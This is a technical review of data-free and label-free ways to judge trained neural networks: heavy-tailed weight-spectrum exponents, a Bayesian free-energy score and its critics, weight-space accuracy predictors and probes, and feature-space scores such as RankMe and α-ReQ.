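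Martin and Hinrichs report that the two conditions occur together in a three-layer test network and in many pretrained models, including VGG, ResNet, Llama and Falcon. This supports the theory, since neither condition implies the other. But they note that SETOL alone does not require an α of 2 for the best quality; that value comes from observation. It is a conjecture that a network whose layers are all ideal has the lowest error possible for its architecture and data.

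The third condition is that the directions belonging to the tail carry what the layer needs to perform well on new data. The formula for quality depends on this condition because it contains only eigenvalues. It gives the same value to a trained layer and to a matrix with the same eigenvalues but random directions, even though replacing the layer with that matrix would ruin many networks. Checking the condition means removing everything outside the tail and measuring the test error again, which requires labels.

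### A free energy from the last layer

In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Joseph Wilson, Mahoney and colleagues start from Bayesian statistics instead. They treat the network as a set of features followed by a final layer, whose weights they model as random draws from a bell curve. The marginal likelihood of the features is the probability of the training labels, averaged over all possible draws. Its negative logarithm is the Bayes free energy, so lower free energy is better.

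The free energy has two main parts: one grows with the size of the weights needed to fit the labels, and the other penalises features so flexible that they could fit many other labels just as well. Computing either part normally requires the training data, but the interpolation assumption removes that need. Let Φ be the matrix of features for the training inputs, Y the matrix of training targets and W the final layer. The assumption is that ΦW = Y exactly, and that W is the smallest matrix for which this holds. W then contains all the necessary information about how features and targets are related. The remaining dependence on Y is the same for every model trained on the same dataset, so it cancels when those models are compared.

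For a final layer with m outputs, let λ₁, …, λₘ be the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and let c be a regularization constant that sets how narrow the bell curve is. The score is

F = (c/2m) Σ λᵢ − (1/2m) Σ ln λᵢ + ½ ln(2π/c)

The constant can come from the weights themselves. F is lowest when c is 1 divided by the mean eigenvalue, and substituting this value gives

F = ½(1 + ln 2π) + ½ ln(A/G)

where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues and G is their geometric mean, the m-th root of their product. The first term is always about 1.42. The second is zero when all the eigenvalues are equal, and positive otherwise.

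For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, A is 6.2 and G is 4, so F is about 1.64. If the smallest eigenvalue were 0.0001 instead of 1, F would rise to 2.54. With a cut-off at 2, α would be 1.96 in both cases, because eigenvalues below the cut-off don't affect it. The two scores can therefore give very different assessments of the same matrix.

The derivation assumes a squared-error loss and a perfect fit to the training data. Image classifiers often come close to fitting their training data, but large language models generally do not, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. Language models also have more outputs than features, because each word piece in the vocabulary is an output, so they use a mirrored formula based on WWᵀ for these models. Strictly, that formula allows comparisons only between models with the same number of features, so the theory does not explain any success it has with language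 models of different widths.

### Why the best spectrum is flat

A score that is lowest for a flat spectrum seems to contradict the claim that heavy tails indicate quality. Wilson and colleagues address this by fitting each spectrum with a distribution with two parameters, κ and β. They define heaviness as the ratio κ/β, which is proportional to the mean eigenvalue and differs from α. They prove that when the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, F has a single minimum as the ratio varies, so a spectrum can be too heavy or too light. With the ratio at its best value, F keeps falling as κ rises.

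Raising κ at a fixed ratio narrows the spectrum without changing the mean eigenvalue. In the limit, the spectrum becomes the Marchenko–Pastur distribution of a random matrix, so the theoretical optimum is the spectrum of an untrained layer.

Wilson and colleagues resolve the contradiction with the interpolation assumption, which limits the score to networks that fit their training data. Random weights generally cannot fit a complex dataset. Among the networks that do fit, the score favours those whose spectra are closest to the random hump. On this reading, a heavy tail is a by-product of learning a difficult dataset, and the best network learns it with the smallest departure from randomness, so a heavier tail does not necessarily mean a better model.

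A user must also already know that a checkpoint has fitted its training data. Wilson and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on images with randomly shuffled labels. Once the network had memorised the labels, the free energy followed the test loss closely, but its absolute level did not distinguish the trained network from the untrained one.

### How well the free energy predicts accuracy

Wilson and colleagues compared the free energy with older scores on image classifiers from torchvision, a public library, with ImageNet accuracy as the measure of quality. They set c from each model's own weights. For all three scores in the table, a lower value should mean a better model, so the rank correlation with accuracy should be negative.

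| Models | Free energy | Alpha-hat | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, older weights | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| ResNets, current weights | −1.00 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| All convolutional models without dropout, current weights | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Models with dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The free energy works well for the group of models it was designed for. It fails for vision transformers and for models with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off features during training. On VGG networks, which use dropout, it has a correlation of 0.81 in the wrong direction. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout keeps complex correlations from forming in the last layer, and that the split into features and final layer may be too crude for vision transformers. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after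 the failures.

The two rows for ResNets may be the most important evidence in the dispute, because the architecture is the same and only the training differs. Alpha-hat ranked the older networks perfectly but had almost no relation to the accuracy of the current ones, and the correlation between average α and accuracy changed sign. Wilson and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned the newer weights so finely that they are in some sense over-regularized. Whatever the cause, a paper meant to support the heavy-tail theory provides some of the clearest evidence that the theory's best-known scores depend on the training recipe.

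There is less evidence for language models. For six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation with accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, was −0.66. For six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, the correlation with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.77. With only six models, a score unrelated to quality would reach −0.77 or lower about one time in 20, and −0.66 or lower about one time in 11. The models in each family also differ greatly in size, so size alone might predict their ranking as well.

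Wilson and colleagues also followed single networks through training and found correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between free energy and test error. But for these curves they fixed c at 1 divided by the mean eigenvalue at the epoch (pass through the data) with the lowest test error, and finding that epoch requires labels.

This choice of c accounts for much of the resemblance between F and the test error. Suppose the eigenvalues mostly grow or shrink together during training, so that each is s times its value at the best epoch, where the mean is A. The part of F that changes is then ½(cAs − ln s), which is lowest when s = 1/(cA). Since c = 1/A, the minimum falls at s = 1, which is the best epoch. If the mean eigenvalue drifts steadily in one direction and the test error first falls and then rises, F must also fall until the best epoch and rise afterwards.

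When the team recalculated c from the weights at every epoch, the correlation for the image classifiers became very poor. They list the need to tune c afterwards as a limitation. For the Pythia models, both the tuned and the recalculated c worked. The Pythia result is better evidence, but test loss falls through most of such a training run, so any quantity that drifts steadily would also correlate with it. The choice of layer also matters. In Pythia-12B, the free energy of the query and key weights in the attention layers correlated strongly in the wrong direction.

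### Same function, different weights

The critics, Mason-Williams and colleagues, start from the fact that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes their norms but not the outputs. The proof for two layers, W₁ and W₂, is short. For any positive number b, ReLU(bz) = b ReLU(z), because multiplying by b does not change which values are negative. Therefore

(1/b) W₂ ReLU(bW₁x) = (1/b) W₂ · b ReLU(W₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

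Multiplying W₁ by b multiplies the eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁ by b². The argument does not apply to the exponent, because b² cancels in the ratios λᵢ/λ_min. It also does not apply to the reduced form of the free energy, because both means grow by the same factor, but it does apply to the free energy with a fixed c.

However, α is unchanged when all the hidden units are rescaled by the same factor, but it can change when each unit has its own. Multiplying each unit's incoming weights by its own positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number still leaves the output unchanged. Suppose W₁ is the 5×5 identity matrix, so the eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁ are all 1. Multiplying the rows of W₁ by 1, √2, 2, √8 and 4 changes those eigenvalues to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. α drops from infinity to 1.72, yet the network computes the same function. So α, like the norms, is not determined by the function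 the network computes.

Mason-Williams and colleagues take their strategy from an earlier dispute over flat minima. A minimum is flat if the training loss barely rises when the weights move a little, and many researchers believed that flat minima generalise better. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling a network's weights can greatly change its flatness without changing the function it computes. Researchers then developed measures that rescaling does not affect, such as relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm. The dispute continues in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026), which argues that a property that rescaling alone can create cannot cause anything. Even if that is true, flatness could still predict generalisation without causing it.

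### Replacing trained layers with random ones

Uniform rescaling does not change α, so Mason-Williams and colleagues tested α by experiment. They undid a layer's training either by restoring the weights it had before training (re-initialisation) or by drawing new random weights from the same distribution (re-randomisation). A layer is robust if the network still works after the change and critical if the network fails. The researchers reason that if α measures a layer's quality, it should stay much the same when a change to the layer does no harm.

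One study trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%, and then changed one layer at a time. Layer 1 is closest to the input.

| Layer | α after training | Points lost by re-initialising | Points lost by re-randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
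| 6 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 86.8 |

Resetting a middle layer to its starting weights did little harm, but giving it new random weights reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Some of the accuracy returned when the new weights were given the signs of the old starting weights, so the signs seem to explain part of the difference. The spectral measure α did not track these changes. It varied over the same wide range under both treatments, and its average rank correlation with accuracy was −0.05.

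The larger models gave similar results. When the team re-randomised each layer of a ResNet34, a vision transformer (ViT), GPT2 and GPT2-Large ten times, the average correlations were between 0.01 and −0.13. The problem is clearest in the ViT, where re-randomising the layers that prepare the input for attention raised their average α to 18, far outside the healthy range, but only lowered the model's accuracy from 79.1% to 77.8%. Re-randomising the final classification layer gave a similar α of 14 and reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An earlier version of the work, *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* (2025), also reported that such scores lose their predictive power in tests of this kind.

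### Training with a fixed spectrum

Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks with a fixed spectrum. In the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, Σ contains the singular values, and U and V contain the directions. The team chose singular values that gave every layer a certain α, froze them and trained only the directions. They trained ten networks with α between 2 and 6, ten with α between 10 and 12, and ten with α between 18 and 20. The networks with α between 18 and 20 reached 90.2% on the digits, and the other two groups did not differ meaningfully from them. All three groups did worse than the ordinary networks, which the team attributes to the strong constraint of frozen singular values.

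A companion experiment started with every singular value equal to 1 and varied which parts of the decomposition could change:

| What training could change | Test accuracy | Average α at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values only | 37.2% | 10.2 |
| U and singular values | 96.5% | 26.2 |
| V and singular values | 97.4% | 33.3 |
| Everything | 97.5% | 34.5 |
| U and V only | 95.5% | about 100,000 |

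The network with frozen singular values still came within two points of the best result, so most of what it learned was in the singular vectors. α ranks the four networks whose singular values could change in exactly the wrong order. The fully trainable network classifies well, but its α is far above any proposed healthy range.

During that network's training, though, α fell from about 249 after the first epoch to 34.5 at the end while accuracy rose, as the theory predicts. But the final level depended on the starting point. In further runs with other starting spectra, a higher α before training generally went with a higher α afterwards. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that trained networks tend to have an α between 2 and 6 partly because developers use standard initialisations. The finding comes from small networks and an easy dataset, but it explains why a threshold learned on ordinary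 models might fail on unusual ones.

### How far the objection reaches

Mason-Williams and colleagues advise against using data-free scores at all. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion.

The near-zero correlations in the replacement tests are not very surprising, because a re-initialised layer and a re-randomised one are both drawn from the same random distribution, and no score computed from that layer's spectrum could distinguish them. The two layers differ in how they fit the rest of the network, which the tests show α cannot detect. α may still be useful for comparing fully trained networks, since none of them has a random layer in the middle.

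A correlation can hold in ordinary cases and disappear under intervention. A barometer helps to forecast the weather, even though moving its needle by hand does not change the weather. Similarly, α could follow how far training has progressed as long as training is what changes it, but rescaling and random replacement change it by other means.

Replacing a layer also preserves the network's function only approximately. Re-initialising layer 4 of the small networks left 97% of the predictions unchanged but raised the test loss by 0.32, so the networks assigned noticeably different probabilities to their answers. An untrained layer of this size has an average α of about 11, and putting one in place of layer 4 would raise the average for the whole network from 4.2 to about 5.4. The higher average correctly indicates a worse network here, but not how much worse, since the same increase can accompany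 a drop of 1.4 points or of 87.

No direct reply to the critics seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but Martin and Hinrichs had already conceded part of the point. They write that the heavy-tail theory describes the best-trained public models, may be biased towards them, and may not cover less successful training. They also advise against using α as a target in training, because the easiest way to produce a heavy tail is to make a few individual weights very large, which is not how ordinary training does it. Given these limits, many of the critics' examples don't count against the theory, but it is also less useful to someone who wants to know whether a checkpoint of unknown origin was trained well.

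Networks that nobody has tampered with provide stronger evidence against the scores. *Position* (2025), which argues that many measures of generalization are fragile, reports that predictions based on norms and flatness measures can change after mild changes to the optimiser or its settings, even when accuracy is stable. It also proves that, for networks whose output does not depend on the scale of their weights, two quite different schedules of learning rate and weight decay can produce the same function with weights of different sizes. Together with the reversal on torchvision's current weights, these results suggest that spectral scores mostly accompany quality rather than measure it, and that the training recipe determines when they do.

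### Choosing models, diagnosing layers and inflating scores

The dispute leaves fewer cases where these scores are useful for choosing among ordinary models. Average α is easiest to justify for checkpoints that share an architecture, initialisation and training recipe, where its changes can track training progress. For convolutional classifiers trained on the same dataset without dropout before the last layer, the reduced free energy is currently better supported. In either case, a change to the training recipe is a reason to check the score against a few labelled results before relying on it again.

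Diagnosing a single layer is harder, because whether a layer has learned something is a separate question from whether the network needs it. A very high α is reasonable evidence that a layer is close to random. An α between 2 and 6 is weaker evidence that a layer has been trained, because among 10,000 untrained layers for each of three common designs, between 6% and 17% fell in that range by chance. α is also a poor measure of a layer's importance. In the small networks, layer 1 had the highest α of the six, which under the theory indicates the weakest training, yet the network depended on that layer's training more than on any other's.

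Mason-Williams and colleagues recommend measures based on data instead. One counts how often a neuron is active in the original layer but not in the changed layer, or the reverse. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.78 in the small networks. It needs inputs but no labels, and it can help find layers that are safe to replace. But it compares a changed layer with the original, so it cannot measure the quality of a single checkpoint.

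A publisher could easily improve a model's score without improving the model. Rescaling individual hidden units changes α but not the model's predictions, so no accuracy test would reveal it. The same method could lower the free energy by making the last layer's eigenvalues more equal. A user can undo this particular manipulation before computing α by rescaling every unit so that its incoming weights have length 1 and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate, but the results would no longer be comparable with published values of α.

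Martin and Hinrichs describe another check, meant for finding faults in training. It randomises the layer's weight matrix and looks for eigenvalues well beyond the edge of the random bulk. Randomising should destroy correlations learned from data, so any large eigenvalues that remain point to a few oversized weights or a similar anomaly. The check would expose a crude manipulation, but it would not catch a developer who fixes the spectrum before training begins. The experiments with frozen singular values show that a developer can choose α in advance, with some loss of accuracy.

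## Can a trained predictor read accuracy from weights?

A fixed formula such as average α assumes that good weights look a certain way, and a new training recipe can make that assumption wrong. The alternative is to learn the relationship between weights and accuracy from examples. A researcher trains many networks, measures each one's accuracy on labelled test data, and fits a second model to predict accuracy from the weights. This predictor can then rate new networks. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the field that has grown out of this idea.

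A predictor that uses only a network's weights estimates accuracy on the task the network has learned. It cannot estimate the network's accuracy on data from another source, because the weights are the same whatever data the network is tested on.

### The Small CNN Zoo

For *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 convolutional networks, 30,000 on each of four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers). Every network had three convolutional layers of 16 filters and a final classification layer, with only 4,970 weights in all. The team varied training settings such as the optimiser, the learning rate, the initialisation and the share of the training data used. They drew each combination of settings at random and used it only once,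 so that near-identical networks could not end up in both the training and the test set of the predictor.

Their best predictor uses summary statistics instead of individual weights. For each of the four layers, it computes the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the weights, and the same seven statistics for the biases, which gives 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers per network. The predictor is a set of gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. The team fitted it on 15,000 networks per dataset and tested it on the rest.

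A predictor built from decision trees explained between 98.4% and 99.3% of the variation in test accuracy using 56 statistics of the weights. The same kind of trees did slightly worse with all 4,970 raw weights (97.0% on CIFAR-10), and a roughly linear model explained only 72.7% using the 56 statistics.

Part of this success is easy to achieve, because many of the networks never learned anything. The most common accuracy on three of the datasets is about 10%, which is chance. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with the optimisers Adam and RMSProp, the largest bias in the final layer is below 0.1 in every network that failed to learn and above 0.1 in all the others. All biases start at zero, so a small maximum probably means that training barely changed them. Training and test accuracy also hardly differ in this zoo. The results therefore show that a predictor can tell from the weights whether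 training worked, but they don't test whether it can detect overfitting.

The 56 statistics also don't capture how the weights are arranged within a layer. Shuffling all the weights in a layer would ruin most trained networks but leave every statistic, and therefore the predicted accuracy, unchanged. Like α, the predictor works only when its inputs come from ordinary training.

### Transfer to other datasets and architectures

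Anyone who has measured the accuracy of thousands of networks on a dataset already has labelled test data for it, and could test the next network directly. Unterthiner and colleagues accept that held-out labelled data would probably give a very strong baseline, and say that their main aim was to understand training. A user without labels needs a predictor fitted on one dataset to work on another.

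A trained predictor can rank networks by accuracy from their weights, but it does so less reliably on datasets other than its own. Kendall's tau between predicted and true accuracy was 0.85 to 0.93 on the predictor's own dataset and 0.60 to 0.80 on the other three. Transfer was best from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and worst from SVHN to MNIST, where the predictor put about one pair of networks in five in the wrong order. The predicted accuracy values did not transfer. Most MNIST networks are more than 60% accurate, but the best CIFAR-10 network reaches only 56%, so a predictor fitted on one of these collections has the wrong scale for the other.

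Transfer to larger networks was weaker. Unterthiner and colleagues applied their CIFAR-10 predictor to 216 ResNets with 32 layers, the best of which reached 93% on the colour version of the dataset. They used only the 14 statistics of the final layer, because these have the same format in any architecture. For the three widths of ResNet, tau was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32. Ranking the same networks by training accuracy, which their developer would already know, gave tau values of 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64.

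### Why hidden units can change places

Statistics of the weights discard the connections between particular units, so later predictors use the weights in more detail. The arbitrary order of the units in a hidden layer then becomes a problem.

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output:

output = 3 · ReLU(2x − 1) + 5 · ReLU(−x + 4)

For x = 2, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 2, so the output is 9 + 10 = 19. Now let the units change places, each keeping its incoming weight, its bias and its outgoing weight:

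output = 5 · ReLU(−x + 4) + 3 · ReLU(2x − 1)

The output is still 19, and it is the same as before for every other x, because the order of terms in a sum does not matter. But the weight file has changed. Listed as incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, the numbers were (2, −1, −1, 4, 3, 5) and are now (−1, 2, 4, −1, 5, 3). A predictor that reads the list from left to right receives two different inputs and may give two different accuracies. (The outgoing weights have to move too. If they stayed in place, the output for x = 2 would be 3 · 2 + 5 · 3 = 21.)

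The n units in a layer can be arranged in n! orders. A network in the Small CNN Zoo has three layers of 16 filters, so about 10⁴⁰ different weight files represent the same function. Unit order does not affect fixed spectral formulas, because reordering the rows or columns of a matrix does not change its singular values.

### Embeddings, symmetric networks and probes

One approach is to learn a compressed description of the weights, known as a hyper-representation. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (Falk, Schürholt and colleagues, 2025) builds on SANE, an earlier method of this kind. SANE cuts the weights into short chunks, and an encoder compresses each chunk into a few numbers from which a decoder reconstructs it. During training the encoder is also given altered copies of each network, some with permuted units, and learns to produce similar descriptions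 for them. This encourages the encoder to ignore the order of the units but does not guarantee that it will. Only the last step uses known accuracies, to train a small predictor, often a linear one, that maps the descriptions to accuracy.

Other researchers build the symmetry into the predictor. They may treat the network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as edges, and combine the information at each node by sums or averages. These do not depend on order, so all reordered copies of a network get the same prediction. Rescaling the units of a ReLU network can also leave its function unchanged. In *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026) added copies of networks rescaled in this way by factors of up to 10,000. Tau fell from 0.915 to 0.516 for a predictor based on simple statistics, but only from 0.926 to 0.924 for one designed for both permutation and rescaling.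 Transformers have even more symmetries, because in an attention head a change to the key weights can undo any invertible change to the query weights.

Probing avoids most of these difficulties by running the network. The predictor feeds every network the same set of artificial inputs, called probes, and estimates accuracy from the outputs. Training adjusts the probes along with the rest of the predictor, so that the outputs become informative about accuracy. The outputs depend only on the function the network computes, so the order of its hidden units does not matter. Probing needs no real data, but it is not strictly data-free, because the user must be able to run the checkpoint on inputs of the right format.

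An earlier method, ProbeGen, uses only a network's outputs on a set of probe inputs. HiddenProbe, which Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Finite Probes Suffice*, also records the activations in the hidden layers and pools them in a way that ignores the order of the units. The paper proves that if a network has q weights and smooth activation functions, its outputs on 2q + 1 probes, chosen almost arbitrarily, determine the whole function. A network with 4,970 weights would need 9,941 probes. If hidden activations are recorded too, a fully connected network generally needs only one more probe than the number of units in its widest layer, given some further conditions on the activation function. No finite number is enough for ReLU networks, because two of them can agree on every probe and differ in between. HiddenProbe uses 128 probes on the convolutional zoos, so the evidence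 that it works there is more experimental than theoretical.

### Results in 2026

The table gives Kendall's tau between predicted and true test accuracy, as Sarangi and colleagues report it. The third column shows the best result in each row among several networks that take only weights as input. The last two rows cover two zoos of about 63,000 small transformers each, one zoo trained on MNIST and the other on AGNews, a collection of news articles sorted by topic.

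| Zoo | Simple statistics | Best weight-reading network | ProbeGen | HiddenProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.915 | 0.935 | 0.947 | 0.957 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 0.843 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10, one architecture | 0.914 | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10, varied architectures | 0.719 | 0.874 | 0.932 | 0.940 |
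| MNIST, transformers | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| AGNews, transformers | 0.841 | 0.914 | 0.885 | 0.916 |

HiddenProbe has the highest tau in every row, though its lead on AGNews is within the statistical error. On CIFAR-10 with one architecture, it puts fewer than 2% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 4% for simple statistics, so six years of work have roughly halved an already small error. On SVHN and both transformer zoos, the best weight reader beats the probing method ProbeGen but not HiddenProbe, so the hidden activations matter. The figures for the older methods come from the papers that introduced them, and small differences may reflect how carefully each team tuned its predictor.

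A high tau is easier to reach when a zoo contains many poor networks, so Tran and colleagues repeated their test on only the transformers with an accuracy of at least 80%. Their predictor's tau fell from 0.911 to 0.892 on MNIST and from 0.914 to 0.896 on AGNews. These drops are modest, but the transformers are very small, with two blocks and 32 features per token.

### When architectures vary

The fifth row of the table is closest to a public hub, where candidates differ in design, because its networks vary in depth, in the number and type of their filters, and in their activation functions. Simple statistics drop to 0.719 and the best weight reader to 0.874, while both probing methods stay above 0.93. A probe's output has the same format whatever network produced it, but a weight reader has to relate matrices that differ in shape and number. Probing results depend heavily on the probes,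 however. A plainer version of probing reached only 0.889, and a graph-based weight reader given access to probes reached about the same level.

Weight readers are also getting better at ranking networks whose architectures they have not seen. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, trained 1,200 vision transformers on CIFAR-100, using 12 training recipes for each of 100 architectures. Their predictor groups weights that a reordering must change together, which shrinks the graph it processes. They tested it by ranking the 12 networks within each unseen architecture. Average tau was 0.80, against 0.55 for the best older weight reader. On architectures larger than any in the predictor's training set, it was 0.75 against 0.58. The first comparison used seven test architectures and the second used eight, and both relied on a single training run of the predictor. The target was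 average loss over clean and distorted images, not accuracy. The older methods were all weight readers, so the comparison does not show whether probing would have done better.

### Does the predictor recognise the training settings?

Weights carry traces of how a network was trained, and training settings alone predict accuracy well. When Unterthiner and colleagues gave their tree models only the settings, the models explained 92% to 94% of the variation in accuracy. A predictor could therefore explain most of the variation by inferring the optimiser or initialisation from the weights and predicting the usual accuracy for networks trained that way. It must also use other information in the weights, because on CIFAR-10 the weight statistics removed about three quarters of the error left when predicting from settings alone. But what it learns about settings may not hold for a checkpoint trained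 with a recipe outside the zoo.

The same doubt applies to Kozyra and Bronstein's 12 recipes, which combine four amounts of training data with three learning rates. A predictor may rank such networks largely by recognising which were trained on more data.

In *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026) used unfinished checkpoints to predict final accuracy and stopped the least promising runs. They then measured how much worse the best survivor was than the best network in the whole population. In two ResNet-18 zoos and one of vision transformers, selection by current accuracy lost 6.4 percentage points on average. A predictor using the history of accuracy and loss lost 0.51 points, and one using only weight statistics lost 0.18. In six convolutional zoos, weight statistics did no better than current accuracy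 (0.60 points against 0.51). The weight statistics identified the best networks almost perfectly in one of the ResNet zoos, but the ResNets differ in width, which can be read from the shapes of their weight matrices. Städeli and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may be relying on such settings, and say that a baseline with direct access to them is needed to separate this effect from other information about accuracy in the weights.

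Keeping the settings fixed can leave little but noise to predict. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) criticises a widely used ResNet-18 zoo because its networks differ only in their random seed, so predicting their accuracy means predicting seed noise. Falk and colleagues tested their embeddings on this zoo, using checkpoints from seven points between epochs 1 and 25. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10 networks explained 92% of the variation in accuracy on that dataset, but also more than 99% of the variation in epoch. Since accuracy rises during training, the first result may mostly reflect how long each network had trained, so it is weak evidence that the embedding could be used to choose between finished models.

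### Tests on full-size public models

No published test appears to show a trained predictor estimating the accuracy of full-size public models. Falk and colleagues came closest by training an encoder on 2,000 vision models from Hugging Face, the largest with 1.3 billion weights, but they tested accuracy prediction only on the laboratory ResNet-18s, which have about 12 million. On those models, the encoder explained 69% of the variation in accuracy for CIFAR-10 and 90% to 92% for two harder datasets, less in each case than encoders trained on laboratory zoos.

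Kozyra and Bronstein ran their predictor on networks as large as GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million weights, but only to measure memory use, so the networks had random weights and invented labels. Sarangi and colleagues leave language models to future work. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* introduces a zoo of vision transformers with up to 86 million weights, a size used in practice, but these networks were trained for the benchmark. Fixed formulas have been tested more widely on public models, since Martin and colleagues tried theirs on hundreds of them.

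It is also hard to train a predictor on public models. In the Hugging Face collection of Falk and colleagues, 31% of the models had names that did not indicate their architecture, and about half came with no information about their training data. Before fitting or checking a predictor on such models, someone would have to decide which task each model is for and measure its accuracy on labelled data.

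## How is a model's feature space scored without labels?

A score computed from a checkpoint's weights is the same for every dataset. Someone with unlabelled inputs from their own task can also run each candidate model on them and examine the features it produces. Feature-space scores treat these features as a cloud of points and summarize its shape in one number.

The procedure is much the same for all of them:

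1. Pass N unlabelled inputs through the network without changing its weights.
2. For each input, take one vector of features from the last layer before any classifier. In a convolutional network this is usually an average over all positions in the image. In a vision transformer it is usually the vector of a special token that summarises the image.
3. Stack the vectors into a matrix X with N rows and d columns, where d is the width of the feature vector.
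4. Compute the score from X.

Scoring the feature space is fast because nothing has to be trained. In *α-ReQ*, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022) computed their score on ImageNet in about 4 minutes, while a linear probe took 58.

### Dimensional collapse and the discarded projector

Most of these scores come from research on self-supervised learning, which trains a network on unlabelled data with an objective built from the data itself. In joint-embedding methods, the network receives two altered versions of the same image, called views, and learns to give them similar features. The network can do this perfectly by giving every image the same features, but those features are useless.

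Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, call this complete collapse. They also describe a less obvious failure, dimensional collapse, in which the features still differ from image to image but are so strongly correlated that they vary in only a few directions. For example, if all 2,048 numbers in a feature vector rise and fall together, they carry no more information than one number.

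Training methods guard against collapse in different ways. SimCLR pushes the features of different images apart, while VICReg and Barlow Twins penalise correlated features. But the training loss is a poor guide to the quality of the resulting model. In Agrawal and colleagues' Barlow Twins runs, the loss did not distinguish the models that did better on later tasks. Developers therefore needed another way to spot poor models, which the first feature scores were meant to provide.

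Collapse can be measured in a model's embeddings or in its features. During training, a joint-embedding method usually adds a small network, the projector, on top of the main network, the backbone. The loss applies to the projector's outputs, called embeddings. After training, the developer discards the projector, and users work with the backbone's outputs, called features.

Some scores were first tested on embeddings, but Arputharaj and colleagues point out that public hubs typically supply only the backbone. *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) argues for measuring backbone features. The results are harder to interpret, but they describe the part of the network that people will use.

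### Counting the directions in use

RankMe is the effective rank of the embeddings, computed from their singular values. The case for it, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, set out, starts from what a linear probe can do. A probe multiplies the embedding matrix Z by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b to every row. Multiplication cannot increase the rank of a matrix, and adding b increases it by at most one, so the predictions P satisfy

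rank(P) ≤ rank(Z) + 1

A linear probe cannot exactly reproduce the correct answers if they form a matrix of higher rank than the feature matrix. Cover's theorem also suggests that higher rank helps, because randomly labelled points are more likely to be linearly separable when they occupy more dimensions.

This argument concerns only accuracy on the training data, and the benefit levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, has ten classes, so the theory gives no reason to prefer a rank of 1,000 to a rank of 500. Garrido and colleagues rely on three observations to connect training accuracy to the accuracy that users care about. The first two, which required labels, are that probes with higher training accuracy also had higher test accuracy and that models with better embeddings had better backbone features. The third is that the ranks measured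 on ImageNet and on other datasets had correlations above 0.99.

The main evidence for RankMe comes from 110 models with the same ResNet-50 backbone, which the team trained on ImageNet with five self-supervised methods and tested on 11 datasets. The team also ran nine searches, each varying one training setting of one method, and picked the model with the highest RankMe from each. On ImageNet, the backbone features of these models were on average 0.4 percentage points less accurate than those of the models chosen with ImageNet labels, and at most 1.4 points less accurate. The loss could be larger on other datasets. In one search, the model chosen by RankMe reached 51.1% accuracy on a car-classification dataset, compared with 55.7% for the model chosen with ImageNet labels.

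Garrido and colleagues describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they advise comparing only runs of the same method. To see why a high rank isn't sufficient, suppose the features vary equally in two directions, both of which help to separate the classes. The two singular values are equal, so the effective rank is 2. Now add two directions of pure noise, as large as the useful ones. All four singular values are equal, so the effective rank rises to 4, but the features contain no new information about the classes. A probe fitted on few labels may even do worse, because it can now fit the noise.

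### How quickly should the variance fall?

Effective rank is highest when all directions have equal variance. α-ReQ instead looks for a particular rate of decline. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the feature covariance, from largest to smallest. Agrawal and colleagues observed that in many networks they roughly follow a power law:

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

Here α is the feature decay exponent. When α is 1, the second direction has half the variance of the first, and the tenth direction has one tenth the variance of the first. When α is 0, all directions have the same variance. Fitting a straight line to a plot of log λᵢ against log i gives an estimate of α, because the line's slope is −α.

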